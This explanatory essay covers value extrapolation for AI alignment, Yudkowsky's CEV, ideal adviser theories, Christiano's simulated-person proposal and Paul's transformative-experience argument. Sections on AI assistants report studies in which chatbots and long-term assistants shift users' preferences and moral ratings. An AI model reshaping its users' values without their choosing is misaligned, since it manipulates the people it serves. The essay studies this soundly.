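# Can an AI know what people would want after changes that transform them?

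## What does it mean to say what a person would want?

People often judge what someone wants by what that person would say under better conditions, such as knowing the facts, having thought more, or having more experience of life. Some proposals for aligning AI (making AI systems act in line with human wishes and interests) would similarly have an AI act on what people would want if they knew more, thought longer or had grown, even where that differs from what they ask for today. This is simplest when the improvement only removes a mistake, and becomes difficult when it would also change what the person cares about, because the improved person may then want things that the present one does not.

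The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) gives a simple case in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes, A and B. He guesses that it is in A and asks for A, but it is in B. A helper who knows this and gives him A has done what he said without doing him any good. Yudkowsky calls Fred's choice of A his "decision", and uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants B even though he asked for A.

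Yudkowsky lists four ways to describe what went wrong when Fred chose box A. First, A disappoints him, and box B would have made him happier. Second, he will predictably regret choosing A, but would not have regretted choosing B. Third, he wanted "the box containing the diamond", and chose A only because he guessed the diamond was there. Fourth, he would have chosen B if he had known where the diamond was. In Fred's case, it hardly matters which description a helper uses, because all four lead to B. Correcting his belief also leaves his values unchanged. Yudkowsky notes that people skip imagining the Fred who knows, because he is so similar to the Fred who guesses, and just say that Fred wants box B.

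Yudkowsky then considers a harder case, in which Fred is a hunter-gatherer from islands where nobody has heard of artificial intelligence, and asks what Fred would want the code of a safe AI to look like. No single fact would settle this. Fred would need years of teaching, answers to moral questions he does not yet know how to ask, and perhaps a better brain. Different possible future Freds would probably produce different AIs, and Yudkowsky wonders whether today's Fred would recognise any of them. Yudkowsky does think that some of Fred's present wishes carry over. For example, Fred would not want anyone to build an AI that covered the solar system with paperclips, even though he may not know what a paperclip is.

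Plenty of ordinary choices sit between these two versions of Fred. Mara is an invented person who has no children and is deciding whether to have one. Her ratings of the two lives depend on when she gives them and on what she has done by then:

| Who is rating | Childless life | Life with a child |
|---|---|---|
| Mara now | 6 | 4 |
| Mara after becoming a parent | 2 | 9 |
| Mara after staying childless | 7 | 3 |

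Today she prefers childlessness by two points. Whichever she chose, she would afterward prefer the life she had, by seven points if she became a parent and by four if she stayed childless.

Yudkowsky's four descriptions agreed about Fred, but they do not agree about Mara. Looking back gives no guidance, because she will be glad of her choice either way. There is also no plain fact that would correct her. She could see the whole table, believe every number in it, and still rate a life with a child at 4, because knowing that she would come to love that life is different from loving it now. Her preference for childlessness may rest on things she does care about, such as her time and her work, so it need not be a bad guess at something else she wanted all along. The remaining description is about happiness. If the ratings measure it, she should have the child, because 9 is higher than 7, but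 this treats ratings from two quite different Maras as if they were on the same scale.

### Preferences, values and the changes that alter them

Two terms help explain the difference between Fred and Mara. A *preference* is a person's ranking of one option above another at a particular time. A *value* is a lasting concern that explains many of a person's preferences. When Fred learns where the diamond is, his preference between the boxes reverses, but the value behind it stays the same. Psychologists draw a similar distinction. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) treat values as goals that hold across situations and whose importance is relative to that of other values. Their example is someone offered a better-paid job in another city, whose partner would rather stay. This person values both career and relationship, and the choice depends on which has priority.

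The distinction has practical consequences for AI. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons, so a preference is evidence of those things but a poor target in itself. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) instead uses "preferences" broadly, for layers that range from short-term wants through practical goals and a sense of identity to abstract values. A person's wants in different layers can conflict even before anything has changed her.

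*Extrapolation* means working out what a person would want under stated changed conditions. An *extrapolation procedure* specifies which changes to make, in what order, and how to determine from the result what the person would want. In Fred's case, the procedure is to tell him where the diamond is and then see which box he names.

Mara's would have to deal with two sorts of change that Fred never undergoes. A person undergoes an *epistemic transformation* when an experience teaches her something she could not have learned without having it. Crockett (2026), in *Transformative Experience*, gives the example of a first taste of durian, a fruit that some people compare to dead rats and others adore. Such reports do not tell a newcomer what it tastes like or whether she will like it. One bite does, without changing the rest of her life. A *personal transformation* is a change in a person's core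 preferences, values or point of view. Ordinary ageing can cause one. Kanwal and Tran cite research in which adolescents give great weight to novelty and the approval of their peers, while older adults give more to emotional stability and a few close relationships. A person can move from the first set of priorities to the second without any single experience having taught her to.

A *transformative experience* teaches a person something they could not have learned without it and also changes what they care about. The philosopher L. A. Paul developed the concept in a 2014 book, using becoming a parent as her main example. She argued that nobody can choose such an experience rationally in the usual way. Some philosophers say that a transformed person is no longer the same person. The terms "earlier self" and "later self" refer to the person before and after a change, without assuming whether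 there is one person or two.

### Prediction, authority and procedure

"What would Mara want?" combines three questions. The prediction question is what the changed person would want. The authority question is whether that want counts for the person now. The procedure question is which change we should imagine. These are hard to tell apart in Fred's case because each is easy to answer. Everybody knows what he would say once he knew about box B, his new preference serves something he already cares about, and there is only one change to consider.

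An AI adviser that could predict all six of Mara's ratings with certainty would still not know what to advise, and real advisers know far less than that.

Mara's present ratings favour childlessness, and those of her later self as a parent favour the child. Both sets correctly report what each self wants, but they don't establish which self has authority over the choice. A later self's satisfaction doesn't count merely because it will be real when it comes. If a pill would make Mara rate a life of counting gravel at 10, the prediction would be perfectly accurate, but hardly anyone would think it gave her a reason to take the pill. It would be just as odd to ignore later selves altogether, since people save for old age partly because they will want the money then. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry, also titled *Transformative Experience*, adds that even with every fact about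 value and future preferences, a self-interested person cannot simply apply the usual rules of choice if she regards the transformed self as somebody else, because that self's happiness would not be hers.

The same gap appears in data from real people. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) describes participants whose moral choices came to depend on fewer features of the scenarios over repeated sessions. They may have settled their views, or they may have stopped weighing all the information. In the second case, an AI would do better to follow their earlier, more careful answers. A model could predict their next choice equally well in either case.

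Choosing a procedure is a separate problem, and it would remain even if everyone agreed that later selves have full authority. Suppose we ask what Mara would want if she knew more and had grown. Ten years of raising a child would add to her knowledge, and most people would count it as growth. The same is true of ten years of adult life without a child, and each would teach her things the other could not. She ends up preferring the child if she becomes a parent, but not if she remains childless. The table records both outcomes, but it doesn't determine which route "had grown" refers to.

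If Mara can learn what parenthood is like only by becoming a parent, and becoming a parent alters her values, then no actual Mara ever has that knowledge along with her present values. A designer might still try to avoid the change by asking what she would want if she had both, but would then have to decide what such a woman is like, since she could not ordinarily exist. A designer who imagines the change instead has to decide when to stop, because a parent in the third week of broken sleep may give different ratings from the same parent twenty years on. Even with all this decided, the question of authority would remain, since Mara could accept that ten years of parenthood is the right change to imagine and still ask why the woman at the end of it should have a say in what she does now.

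### Why AI raises the matter

People have always guessed at what their friends, children and patients would want. An AI system that helps someone for years has to do it constantly. In December 2026 OpenAI opened its "dots", personal assistants that take on continuing responsibilities, to Plus subscribers worldwide. OpenAI promises in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* that they "learn what matters to you" and find ways to help before the user asks. Such an assistant must decide whether to act on what its user asked for this morning, what she has wanted over the last five years, or what she would say after thinking it over. Some developers have already written the last of these into their models' instructions. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic intends its Claude models to behave, asks Claude to attend to users' immediate desires,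 deeper goals and long-term flourishing. It also says that acceptable forms of reliance on Claude are those a person "would endorse on reflection". That is a sensible test for most requests, but for Mara it matters a good deal whether she reflects before or after having the child.

An assistant may also change the wants it is supposed to serve. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather share an emotional experience with a human or an AI, then assigned them a partner at random. Five minutes with the AI made people more willing to choose AI in future, including those who had asked for a human. In a 28-day study of 981 people, daily conversations with an AI moved preferences toward AI and away from humans, though only when the talk was personal. This looks like a small version of Mara's situation, in which taking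 an option makes a person favour it, but it could equally be Fred's. The shift in preference alone does not show whether participants came to care less about being heard by another human or corrected a belief by discovering that AI was better at this than they had supposed.

The evidence that AI changes values is weaker than the evidence that it changes preferences. Rahman and colleagues had 200 adults give advice on real dilemmas, some of them after spending up to ten minutes with a chatbot whose instructions named no values and told it not to recommend anything. Compared with people who read a fixed AI-written text, those who chatted gave more priority to personal interests relative to social ones, by roughly a third to a half of a standard deviation. The difference had almost disappeared by the next task, so what changed was not a lasting concern. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in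 *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, found a longer-lasting change with a chatbot that was trying to persuade. Among the 47 people who came back after two weeks, ratings of the scenarios on a nine-point scale of immorality fell from about 7.5 to 7.0 after the chat and were 6.8 at the follow-up, while neutral chats made no detectable difference. The sample is small, and a change in how people rate a few scenarios is much less than a change in a value in the sense used here.

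People can also think well of an AI adviser without being influenced by it. In an experiment reported in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants found AI advisers more rational, trustworthy and convincing than human ones, but made much the same decisions about donating money as people who received no advice.

Over long-term use, an assistant would both learn a person's wants and alter them. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models this process, using V for a user's values and M for the assistant's estimate of them. At each step, M moves a fraction λ of the way toward V, and the assistant's influence shifts the user's values by α(M − V), where α is the strength of that influence. Because M averages over the past, the assistant pulls the user toward their past values,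 and with a large α and a small λ the user adapts slowly when circumstances change. Such an assistant, after years with Mara, would tend to keep her childless, even though nobody had decided that her present self's wants should take priority. The pull is an assumption of the model, and the simulations contain no real users. Tomašev and colleagues also concede that their model does not distinguish useful change from harmful change, and that a pull toward past values could sometimes protect people.

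## How have people proposed to extrapolate a person's wants?

Philosophers were asking what better-informed people would want long before anyone proposed it as a goal for AI. Most were trying to explain what makes a person's life go well for her, which they call her good or her well-being. The simplest explanation in terms of wants is that something is good for her if she desires it. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a woman desperate to marry her high school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and that the marriage would be unhappy. Like Fred, she wants the wrong thing because of a mistake. Philosophers usually fix this problem by counting only what a person would want if she knew the facts.

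The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick reached a version of this repair in *Methods of Ethics* (1874) while considering a problem very like Mara's. A lack of regret doesn't show that a person chose well, because some kinds of conduct change people's desires until they want a lesser good more than a greater one. A man who lives "the life of a contented pig" until he dies has no regrets. To avoid this problem, Sidgwick suggests, one would have to say that a man's good is what he would *now* desire if he foresaw the consequences of everything he could do. He would foresee his later contentment as one of those consequences and judge it by the desires he has today. On this definition, Mara's good is to stay childless, at least if believing the numbers in her table counts as foreseeing what they describe.

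In the twentieth century, John Rawls tied a person's good to the plan of life the person would choose after careful reflection on all the relevant facts, including what it would be like to carry out each plan. Richard Brandt instead tested the desires themselves. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), he called a desire rational if it would survive repeated and vivid exposure to relevant information, which he called "cognitive psychotherapy". For example, a craving for cigarettes might fade under this treatment, but a love of music presumably would not.

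### From informed self to ideal adviser

These theories require more than knowledge of the facts, as Shemmer (2011) explains in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*. The person must be able to understand what she learns. She must also have experienced the lives open to her, because even to know how two films affect her, she has to see both. And she must be instrumentally rational, meaning that she chooses effective means to her ends.

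These additions produce someone very unlike the original person. Shemmer imagines an uneducated labourer whose fully informed self has learned mathematics and enjoys proving complicated theorems. That self may long to work on a hard problem, but this longing has little bearing on what would make the labourer's life go well. An informed self can also lack wants that the actual person ought to have. For example, an informed self who already speaks Portuguese won't want lessons, though the actual person may need them.

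Peter Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, and a companion essay, dealt with this by turning the informed self into an adviser. In the wording that Shemmer quotes, a person's good is "what he would want himself to want, or to pursue", if he contemplated his present situation with full and vivid information about himself and his circumstances, and made no errors in his thinking or his choice of means. With A for the actual person and A⁺ for the informed one, the formula is:

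*x is good for A if and only if A⁺, contemplating A's situation, would want A to want x.*

What A⁺ wants for her own life no longer counts, so the Portuguese speaker can recommend lessons and the mathematician can recommend something that suits a labourer. Accounts of this kind are called *ideal adviser* theories.

These proposals are appealing partly because a claim about what an informed person would want is a claim about psychology. *Moral Realism* opens by observing that most people now struggle to imagine facts that could make moral judgments true or false. *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (2025) attributes to Railton the view that nonmoral values, such as a person's own good, depend on natural facts and perhaps reduce to them, regardless of anyone's opinion. If that is right, Mara could be mistaken about her own good, and somebody else could in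 principle discover the mistake.

The formula leaves open how the adviser decides what to recommend. Shemmer describes an adviser who wants a life of leisure for himself and a life of hard work for his actual self. This adviser seems perverse, and his advice wouldn't convince us that hard work is good for the actual person. Requiring him to be benevolent would be circular, because being benevolent means promoting someone's well-being, which is what the formula is supposed to explain. Shemmer instead requires the advice to be reasonable, and justifiable at least in principle to someone the actual person has good reason to trust.

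This requirement matters when an informed self has changed in a way that is consistent with the facts but not required by them. In Shemmer's example, an adviser who has undergone a religious conversion may think that his actual self should convert too, while the actual self can reasonably decline. The same might be true of Mara and an adviser who had raised a child. Shemmer concludes that even with these constraints, the result does not match what people ordinarily count as part of their well-being. He also sets aside a more basic objection, raised by David Sobel and Connie Rosati in the 1990s, that no single adviser could take up all the points of view needed to compare a person's possible lives.

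### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky instead uses the same idea to choose a goal for an extremely powerful AI. Under *coherent extrapolated volition* (CEV), the AI would work out what humanity would want given a list of improved conditions, and act where those wants agree. Some clauses of the proposal describe changes to the people, and others describe how to combine the results and correct the procedure itself.

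"Knew more" covers cases like Fred and his boxes, where a single fact changes his answer. "Thought faster" covers cases in which people have the facts but have not worked out what follows from them. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might think for another week and find a way they prefer, using three ropes and a teddy bear. Yudkowsky extends this clause to include thinking better, for instance with more neurons.

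The phrase "were more the people we wished we were" accounts for people's wish to be rid of parts of themselves. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says his reason is that Steve hurts people. An AI that could inspect Fred's mind finds that his real reason is hatred and that he made up the one he gave. It also finds that Fred believes hatred is never a good reason to kill, that he hopes to outgrow hatred, and that this hope would deepen over the years. If his hatred were weaker, he would be horrified at ever having wanted Steve dead. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the killing out of Fred's volition, even though Fred has decided to do it.

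Yudkowsky includes the phrase "had grown up farther together" because people do not develop alone. The AI has to model how people would influence one another, including the social forces that make them kinder, rather than extrapolate who each person would become by making all their decisions in isolation.

The AI then has to combine the results. It may act where the extrapolation "converges rather than diverges", but it should keep the options open and wait where humanity's future depends on decisions that people have yet to make. Wishes that "cohere rather than interfere" add up, but not by simple majority vote, so a strong and settled preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60%.

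The last two clauses apply the procedure to itself. "Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" means that the AI first checks which of his desires Fred would want it to take into account, then works out what he wants. "Interpreted as we wish that interpreted" lets the procedure be rewritten or replaced if people would prefer that. Yudkowsky therefore calls CEV an "initial dynamic", a starting procedure for finding out what sort of AI people want. He guesses that they would want one that provides emergency help and a few background rules, without optimising the details of individual lives. Such an AI would probably leave Mara's decision to her. Her case still tests the method, because CEV requires extrapolating individuals, at least approximately, before looking for agreement among them.

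### Spread, muddle, distance and the right to object

Yudkowsky proposes three measures of how far to trust an extrapolation, and admits that they are makeshift. *Spread* is unpredictability, such as a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when you would not want a banana if you got one, but would complain indignantly if you didn't get one. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated want to your present self. At short distance, you would readily agree once it was explained. At medium distance, you would need a long education before it became obvious, and at long distance, you would find it incomprehensible.

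Yudkowsky recommends that human helpers extrapolate only a short distance, because people extrapolate one another badly and are too fond of interfering for others' own good. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, a human helper should accept his answer. Yudkowsky allows an AI to extrapolate further, but says that distance, muddle and spread should weaken a positive instruction from an extrapolated self much faster than they weaken a warning.

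In his example, there is an 80% probability that our unimaginably distant future selves would attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons we cannot understand. This may not be a good reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but it probably is a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes that exist. What distant selves would want can thus more easily justify preventing an outcome than pursuing one. The reasoning is that preventing one narrow sort of future leaves most others open, whereas steering toward one closes off nearly all the others.

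These safeguards can all fail in Mara's case. She has only two options, so vetoing one forces the other. Muddle doesn't apply to her because it describes people who would be dissatisfied either way, and she would be satisfied with either outcome. Spread applies only if nobody can tell whether an improved Mara would have had a child. If she would predictably have stayed childless, the extrapolation yields a firm preference for childlessness, even though parenthood would have given her an even firmer preference for having the child.

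The veto rule is also a less settled part of CEV than the cheesecake example suggests. Later in the same essay, Yudkowsky decides that his rules about how much agreement the AI needs before it acts should not be part of the core proposal. He worried that if every large change needed overwhelming agreement, humanity might be unable to escape a mistake in the programmers' original design. The rules might still appear in a starting procedure, but only if they did not get in the way of improving it.

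Yudkowsky is firmer about what should happen when the extrapolation becomes too chaotic, with too much spread and muddle. A young AI must let the attempt fail "visibly and safely" rather than guess. It should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way. He would first allow a little experimentation, such as extrapolating somewhat further or changing the order of the steps. If there was still no agreement, the AI should conclude that humanity does not want anything in the relevant sense. He also considers appointing a "Last Judge", a broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no before the AI acted on it.

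### A theory of the good and a way of estimating it

An ideal adviser theory is an account of what is good for a person, so a single case in which it gives no answer, or an absurd one, counts against it. A shutdown rule would not remove that objection. CEV is a method for estimating what people would want, so it can be useful even if it gets some cases wrong and gives no answer in others.

Yudkowsky later explained the difference by comparing it with chess. A philosopher might tell a programmer to make the computer play good moves, meaning wise, well-informed moves that will not later turn out to be bad. This may be true, but no one can program it. The programmer needs a test that a computer can use to tell whether a position is a win, and a way to search the possible moves. Even if a full search would take far too long, the programmer then has something definite to approximate. CEV is supposed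 to make "what would benefit people" definite in the same way, by starting with a model that predicts a person's decisions and then changing it in specified ways.

This protects CEV from several objections to ideal advisers. The AI does not need a single mind that has lived every possible life if it can estimate the result another way. Yudkowsky says the modelling only has to be good enough, and that predictions about a whole population may be more reliable than predictions about any one member. CEV also does not have to settle what "good" means. Yudkowsky denies that it has any moral authority, and says he would not be obliged to change his opinions if its results conflicted with them.

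The protection has limits, because an estimate needs a defined target. Yudkowsky himself illustrates this with a procedure that imagines replacing Fred with a potted plant and decodes the waving of its leaves. A computer could do this, and one could call it extrapolating Fred's volition, but it would have nothing to do with what Fred wants. Mara's two ways of growing up raise the same problem less absurdly, since better modelling would not reveal which of them the AI was supposed to estimate.

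### Christiano's simulated person

In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2012) tried to write an exact definition of what someone would conclude after long reflection, which would help an AI that has to approximate it. "Indirect normativity" is Nick Bostrom's term for giving an AI a process that determines what it should value, instead of a list of values. Christiano did not consider his version an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI, but he thought it was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions.

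*Formalizing value extrapolation* summarises the basic idea as taking a simulation of a human, placing it in a hypothetical environment with powerful resources, and adopting whatever values it eventually decides on. The definition's two main ingredients are a mathematical description of a particular human brain and an idealised computer with unlimited power. The description would be found by searching for a model that fits data from brain scans. The simulated person can use the computer however he likes, and might begin by making himself comfortable and creating colleagues, either copies of himself or simulations of other people. The process eventually outputs a number, and the AI's goal in the real world is to make that number as high as possible.

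The AI can affect the output of this hypothetical process because the simulated people can use their computer to simulate our world, including the AI, and give a higher number if it behaves well. The AI never has to run the process. It only has to reason about what the output would be, much as a person can be confident that a wise friend would disapprove of torture without simulating the friend's brain. The scheme is attractive because people facing a catastrophe can concentrate on avoiding it, while someone "on a more relaxed schedule" takes on the hard philosophical question of what is valuable.

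One reader doubted whether the AI could reason about the answer in this way. The brain-scan data could be replaced with a cryptographic hash, a string computed from the data that nobody can feasibly reverse, along with an instruction to recover the data by trying every possibility. The mathematical definition would still pick out the same person, and we could still tell that torture would probably score badly, but an AI looking only at the definition could not. So the fact that we can predict the simulated person's verdict does not show that the AI could. Christiano's scheme allows the AI to use people's understanding of one another, if necessary by asking them, but the same reader pointed out that nobody knows how to ask about "torture" in formal terms.

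The simulated person might also change along the way. Christiano accepts this, and notes that the person would soon realise his situation is hypothetical. He expects that this discovery would change his own views about how much hypothetical people matter. Other readers suggested that someone who has to build his whole environment from scratch may find that early choices shape all the later ones, and that someone with unlimited power over his surroundings may get absorbed in pleasure and never finish the task. The simulated people might also be selfish, and direct the AI to serve them instead of the living people it was built to help.

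### Editing a person and running her forward

These proposals rely on two different operations. One edits a model of the person, for example by replacing her false beliefs with true ones, and then checks what the edited model chooses. The other runs the model forward through experience and reflection, and checks what it chooses at the end. Yudkowsky mentions both when he explains how extrapolation might work. His examples are inserting new knowledge into your mind, which is an edit, and having you think for a year and seeing what your opinion would be after fifty years of growing up, which are both runs.

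A little notation makes the difference clearer. Suppose that a model of Mara has beliefs B and values V, and that C(B, V) is the option she chooses. If B* stands for true beliefs, an edit gives

C(B*, V).

Her values are the same V as before. In a run, each new experience E acts on the beliefs and values that the previous step produced:

(Bₜ₊₁, Vₜ₊₁) = F(Bₜ, Vₜ, Eₜ).

After T steps, the result is C(B_T, V_T). Nothing in this formula keeps V_T close to her original values. Each change in her values can affect what she seeks out next and how she responds to it, so a series of small steps may leave her with values she would have rejected at the start.

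Yudkowsky's later example of an edit involves a person about to drink a glass of bleach that he believes is water. An accurate model of him will predict that he drinks it. If the AI adds its own knowledge of the glass to the model and runs the decision again, the modeled person asks for water. This assumes that beliefs and values can be separated cleanly, and Yudkowsky concedes that an accurate model of human decisions would be very messy. An edit can also change a value directly, as when the AI reduces Fred's hatred of Steve, but then whoever specifies the edit also decides how much to change the value.

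| Part of a proposal | What an edit can supply | What needs a run |
|---|---|---|
| Full and vivid information (ideal adviser) | Facts about each option | Anything a person learns only by living through an option |
| "Knew more" (CEV) | Facts, such as where the diamond is | Anything a person learns only by living through it |
| "Thought faster" (CEV) | A faster or larger brain | The thinking itself |
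| "More the people we wished we were" (CEV) | Less of a trait that the person disowns | Whether the wish to lose the trait lasts |
| "Grown up farther together" (CEV) | Very little | Years of experience among other people |
| Simulated person with unlimited computing | The starting copy of the person | Everything that happens afterward |

How much a person's values could change also depends on how long the extrapolation runs. A week spent on the banana problem is unlikely to change what anyone values. Growing up farther together could change almost anything, and so could the clauses that let CEV revise itself, if the people who approve the revisions have already changed. Christiano's process is the most open-ended, because he wants the simulated person to be able to carry out arbitrarily long calculations. That rules out a simple safeguard that halts any calculation after a fixed number of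 steps.

A designer who worried about such changes could permit only edits. Yudkowsky wants more because he hopes extrapolation will reveal which of today's normal practices people will one day regard as crimes, as they came to regard slavery. Correcting factual errors might expose some of these practices, but people may recognize others only after their values have developed, so an AI that held everyone's values fixed would miss them.

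An edit could give Mara every number in her table. But the AI might have to simulate her life as a parent to add what only a parent knows, and that would lose the values the edit was meant to preserve.

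## Can anyone know what a transforming experience is worth before having it?

Before deciding whether to become a parent, Mara might well want to know things she could learn only by becoming one. For this reason, L. A. Paul claims that nobody can rationally choose a transformative experience in the usual way, which for Mara would mean imagining what parenthood would be like for her.

*Becoming a Vampire*, the first chapter of Paul's 2014 book, opens with an invented case in which you have one chance to become a vampire, permanently, through a painless bite. Your friends, whose interests and lives were much like yours, have all accepted. They love their new lives and tell you that a human cannot understand what being a vampire is like. You would naturally compare the two lives and choose the better one, but you know only your own. Your friends know both, but they now judge them by a vampire's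 preferences.

Paul borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Frank Jackson to support the claim that some knowledge comes only with experience. Mary is a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room, where she has learned every scientific fact about light, eyes and brains. When she leaves and sees something red, she learns what seeing red is like. Jackson meant this to show that the physical facts leave something out. Paul needs only the point that Mary could not have learned what seeing red is like while in her room. Paul adds that Mary cannot tell beforehand whether red will delight or frighten her, or how strongly.

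Paul's argument, as she gives it in the book and in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (2015), goes roughly as follows:

1. A person can learn what some experiences are like only by having them.
2. Having a first child is normally one of these experiences.
3. Someone deciding in the ordinary way whether to have a child wants to know how good each life would be for her, and that depends largely on what each would be like.
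4. She can justifiably put a value on what a life would be like only if she can imagine it, and she can imagine it only if she has experienced something of that kind.
5. So before she has a child, she cannot justifiably put even a rough value on having one.
6. The expected value of an option is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, all added up. Without the values, there is nothing to add.
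7. So she cannot compare having a child with staying childless, and neither choice is rational if she makes it this way.

Ordinary uncertainty affects the probabilities in step 6. A gambler knows what the prize is worth to him, but not whether he will win it. Paul's prospective parent doesn't know what the outcomes would be worth to her, so the usual rules for choosing without probabilities don't help. One such rule, maximin, picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. A diner in an unfamiliar restaurant can use it to order steak instead of an oddly flavored fish, because he has eaten good and bad fish before. A visitor to Australia who has never tasted anything like Vegemite can't use it, because he can list "delicious" and "disgusting" as outcomes but doesn't know how delicious or how disgusting. A prospective parent can't decide using only the things she does know, such as the cost,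 because the unknown part might be good or bad enough to outweigh them.

If Paul is right, Mara has no justification for rating life with a child a 4, so she can't use that rating to justify preferring childlessness, which she rates a 6. Even if the 4 later proved accurate, she would only have guessed correctly.

Friedman (2015), in *Epistemically Transformative Experience*, points out that decision theory does not imply that Mara is irrational. It covers how to act on consistent preferences, generally regardless of where they came from. Paul adds the requirement that preferences rest on information about the outcomes. Friedman finds this plausible, because there seems to be something wrong with preferring one new ice cream flavor to another when you know only their names. The dispute is over how much information a person needs.

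### Similar experiences and better imaginations

The simplest reply to Paul is to deny step 2. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry *Transformative Experience* collects several versions of this reply. Elizabeth Harman argues that caring for a much younger sibling, or watching a close friend become a parent, gives someone evidence about what parenthood is like. Krishnamurthy goes further and says people can know what it is like from similar types of experience. Sharadin (2015) starts from parts of parenthood that anyone can predict, such as losing sleep and money. Many childless people know how those feel, and Sharadin argues that the reasonable expectations they can form are enough for a rational choice.

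Paul answers that looking after other people's children differs in kind from raising your own. A babysitter learns how to hold a bottle, but does not go through the hormonal changes of new parents or feel what they feel for their own child. In *Transformative Choice* (2015), she replies to Harman that if Harman's earlier experiences were similar enough, Harman already knew what parenthood was like, and having a child did not transform her in the relevant way.

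This protects Paul's argument by limiting it to fewer people, leaving out the many whose experience is somewhat similar. Friedman illustrates the difficulty with a shark attack, which hardly anyone has been through but which Paul seems to accept we can rationally prefer to avoid. Nobody takes seriously the possibility that you would feel ecstasy as the shark bit you, so Friedman asks why we should worry about similar doubts over having children. Paul could reply that the evidence about sharks all points the same way, whereas parents disagree with one another. But that would turn her objection into one about mixed evidence, which people also face in many choices that don't transform them.

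Other critics think the problem is our imaginations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, Amy Kind holds that imagining a transformative experience differs only in degree from imagining an ordinary one. Someone who can imagine babysitting might gradually work up to imagining parenthood. Nomy Arpaly blames our "crappy" imaginations, which miss important details. Few people have considered, for instance, that coffee drunk by a giraffe would be cold by the time it reached the stomach. People can also be so confident in their imaginations that they ignore better evidence, as when a family refuses to believe a depressed relative's account of how she feels.

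In *Reply to Symposiasts* (2019), Paul responds to a similar suggestion from the philosopher Jenann Ismael. Paul agrees that we can train our imaginations, but thinks that an "epistemic wall" remains, which no novel or film can get us over. She gives the example of telling a Vietnam veteran that you know what the war was like because you have seen a graphic film about it. The veteran would be right to object. Still, someone who has seen the film can know that the fighting was terrible, and a rough idea of how good or bad something is may be enough for step 6. Paul's argument is most convincing when people have no similar experience to build on, as when someone born deaf wonders what it would be like to hear.

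### The mystery box

Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, accept that people cannot fully know what such experiences are like, but dispute step 4. They imagine a fairground attraction called the Mystery Closet (a mystery box in the Stanford Encyclopedia's retelling). Entry is free, and customers have an experience that almost none of them has had before. Thousands have gone in, and all of them say they greatly valued it. Mary reads about this in her room. She doesn't know what happens inside, but she has excellent evidence that she would value it, so it would be rational for her to go in.

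The example relies on a difference between what an experience is like and how much someone values it. We can often judge how much someone values an experience without knowing what it is like. Anyone watching a dog chase a seagull along a beach can tell that it is having a good time, without knowing what it is like to be a dog. People who have never been tortured know enough to turn down an offer of a couple of dollars to undergo it.

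Dougherty and colleagues suspect that Paul's examples seem convincing because they mix two kinds of ignorance. "Qualia-ignorance" is not knowing what a particular experience is like. "Which-ignorance" is not knowing which of several experiences you will have. If Mary can't tell whether seeing red will bring her joy or fear, she has which-ignorance, which decision theory is designed to handle. Suppose she reads that half the people who eat durian quite like it and half find it slightly nauseating. She can give each outcome a probability of one half, then decide whether to take the risk.

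Paul has conceded much of this. She told Dougherty and colleagues that Mary could rationally rely on other people's reports about the closet and this simplified durian. By 2019, she was writing that expert advice "solves the value gap problem", though it doesn't help people understand what the experience is like. She still sees a difficulty in how widely people's reports vary, as they do in the surveys she cites on parenthood. Many suggest that parents with children at home are less satisfied with their lives on average, but one found that fathers were more satisfied and mothers were not.

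Dougherty and colleagues agree that such evidence is hard to use, but say the difficulty has nothing to do with transformation. They borrow an example from the philosopher Adam Elga, in which a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a smaller tube of toothpaste. It is hard to give a precise probability that the next item will be toothpaste, even though everybody knows what toothpaste is like.

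### When the percentages may not apply

Sarah Moss offers a reason to think that even plentiful reports may leave a prospective parent without knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry explains her view with an example in which 50% of people who give birth describe it as miraculous. Suppose that only 10% of women who decline an epidural say this. A pregnant woman who is going to decline can't claim to know that she has a 50% chance of finding birth miraculous. Nor can a woman who is unsure whether she will decline, because she can't rule out belonging to that group.

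A *reference class* is the group of similar people whose outcomes we use to predict one person's. A prospective parent may not know which of her traits put her in a different reference class from the people in the survey. If so, Moss argues, she does not even know the probability that parenthood will go well for her.

However, Moss's argument is about knowledge, and Dougherty and colleagues need only a reasonable estimate. Someone can make a sensible bet without knowing the true odds, and a woman with no idea whether she will have an epidural could reasonably put the chance at 50% for now. But she should not rely on that estimate too heavily, since learning one more fact about herself could lower it to 10%.

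An estimate of this kind also assumes that Mara can list the possible outcomes. Daniel Villiger's 2024 survey of the debate, also titled *Transformative Experience*, reports a proposal by Steele and Stefánsson that transformative choices are part of a more general problem, which is how to act rationally when you expect your awareness to grow. A person's awareness grows when she recognizes possible outcomes she hadn't considered before. Mara may have thought of joy, exhaustion and regret, but ten years into parenthood she might care most about something she couldn't describe today. She can't assign a probability to that outcome now, but she can expect to discover something of the sort and plan for it.

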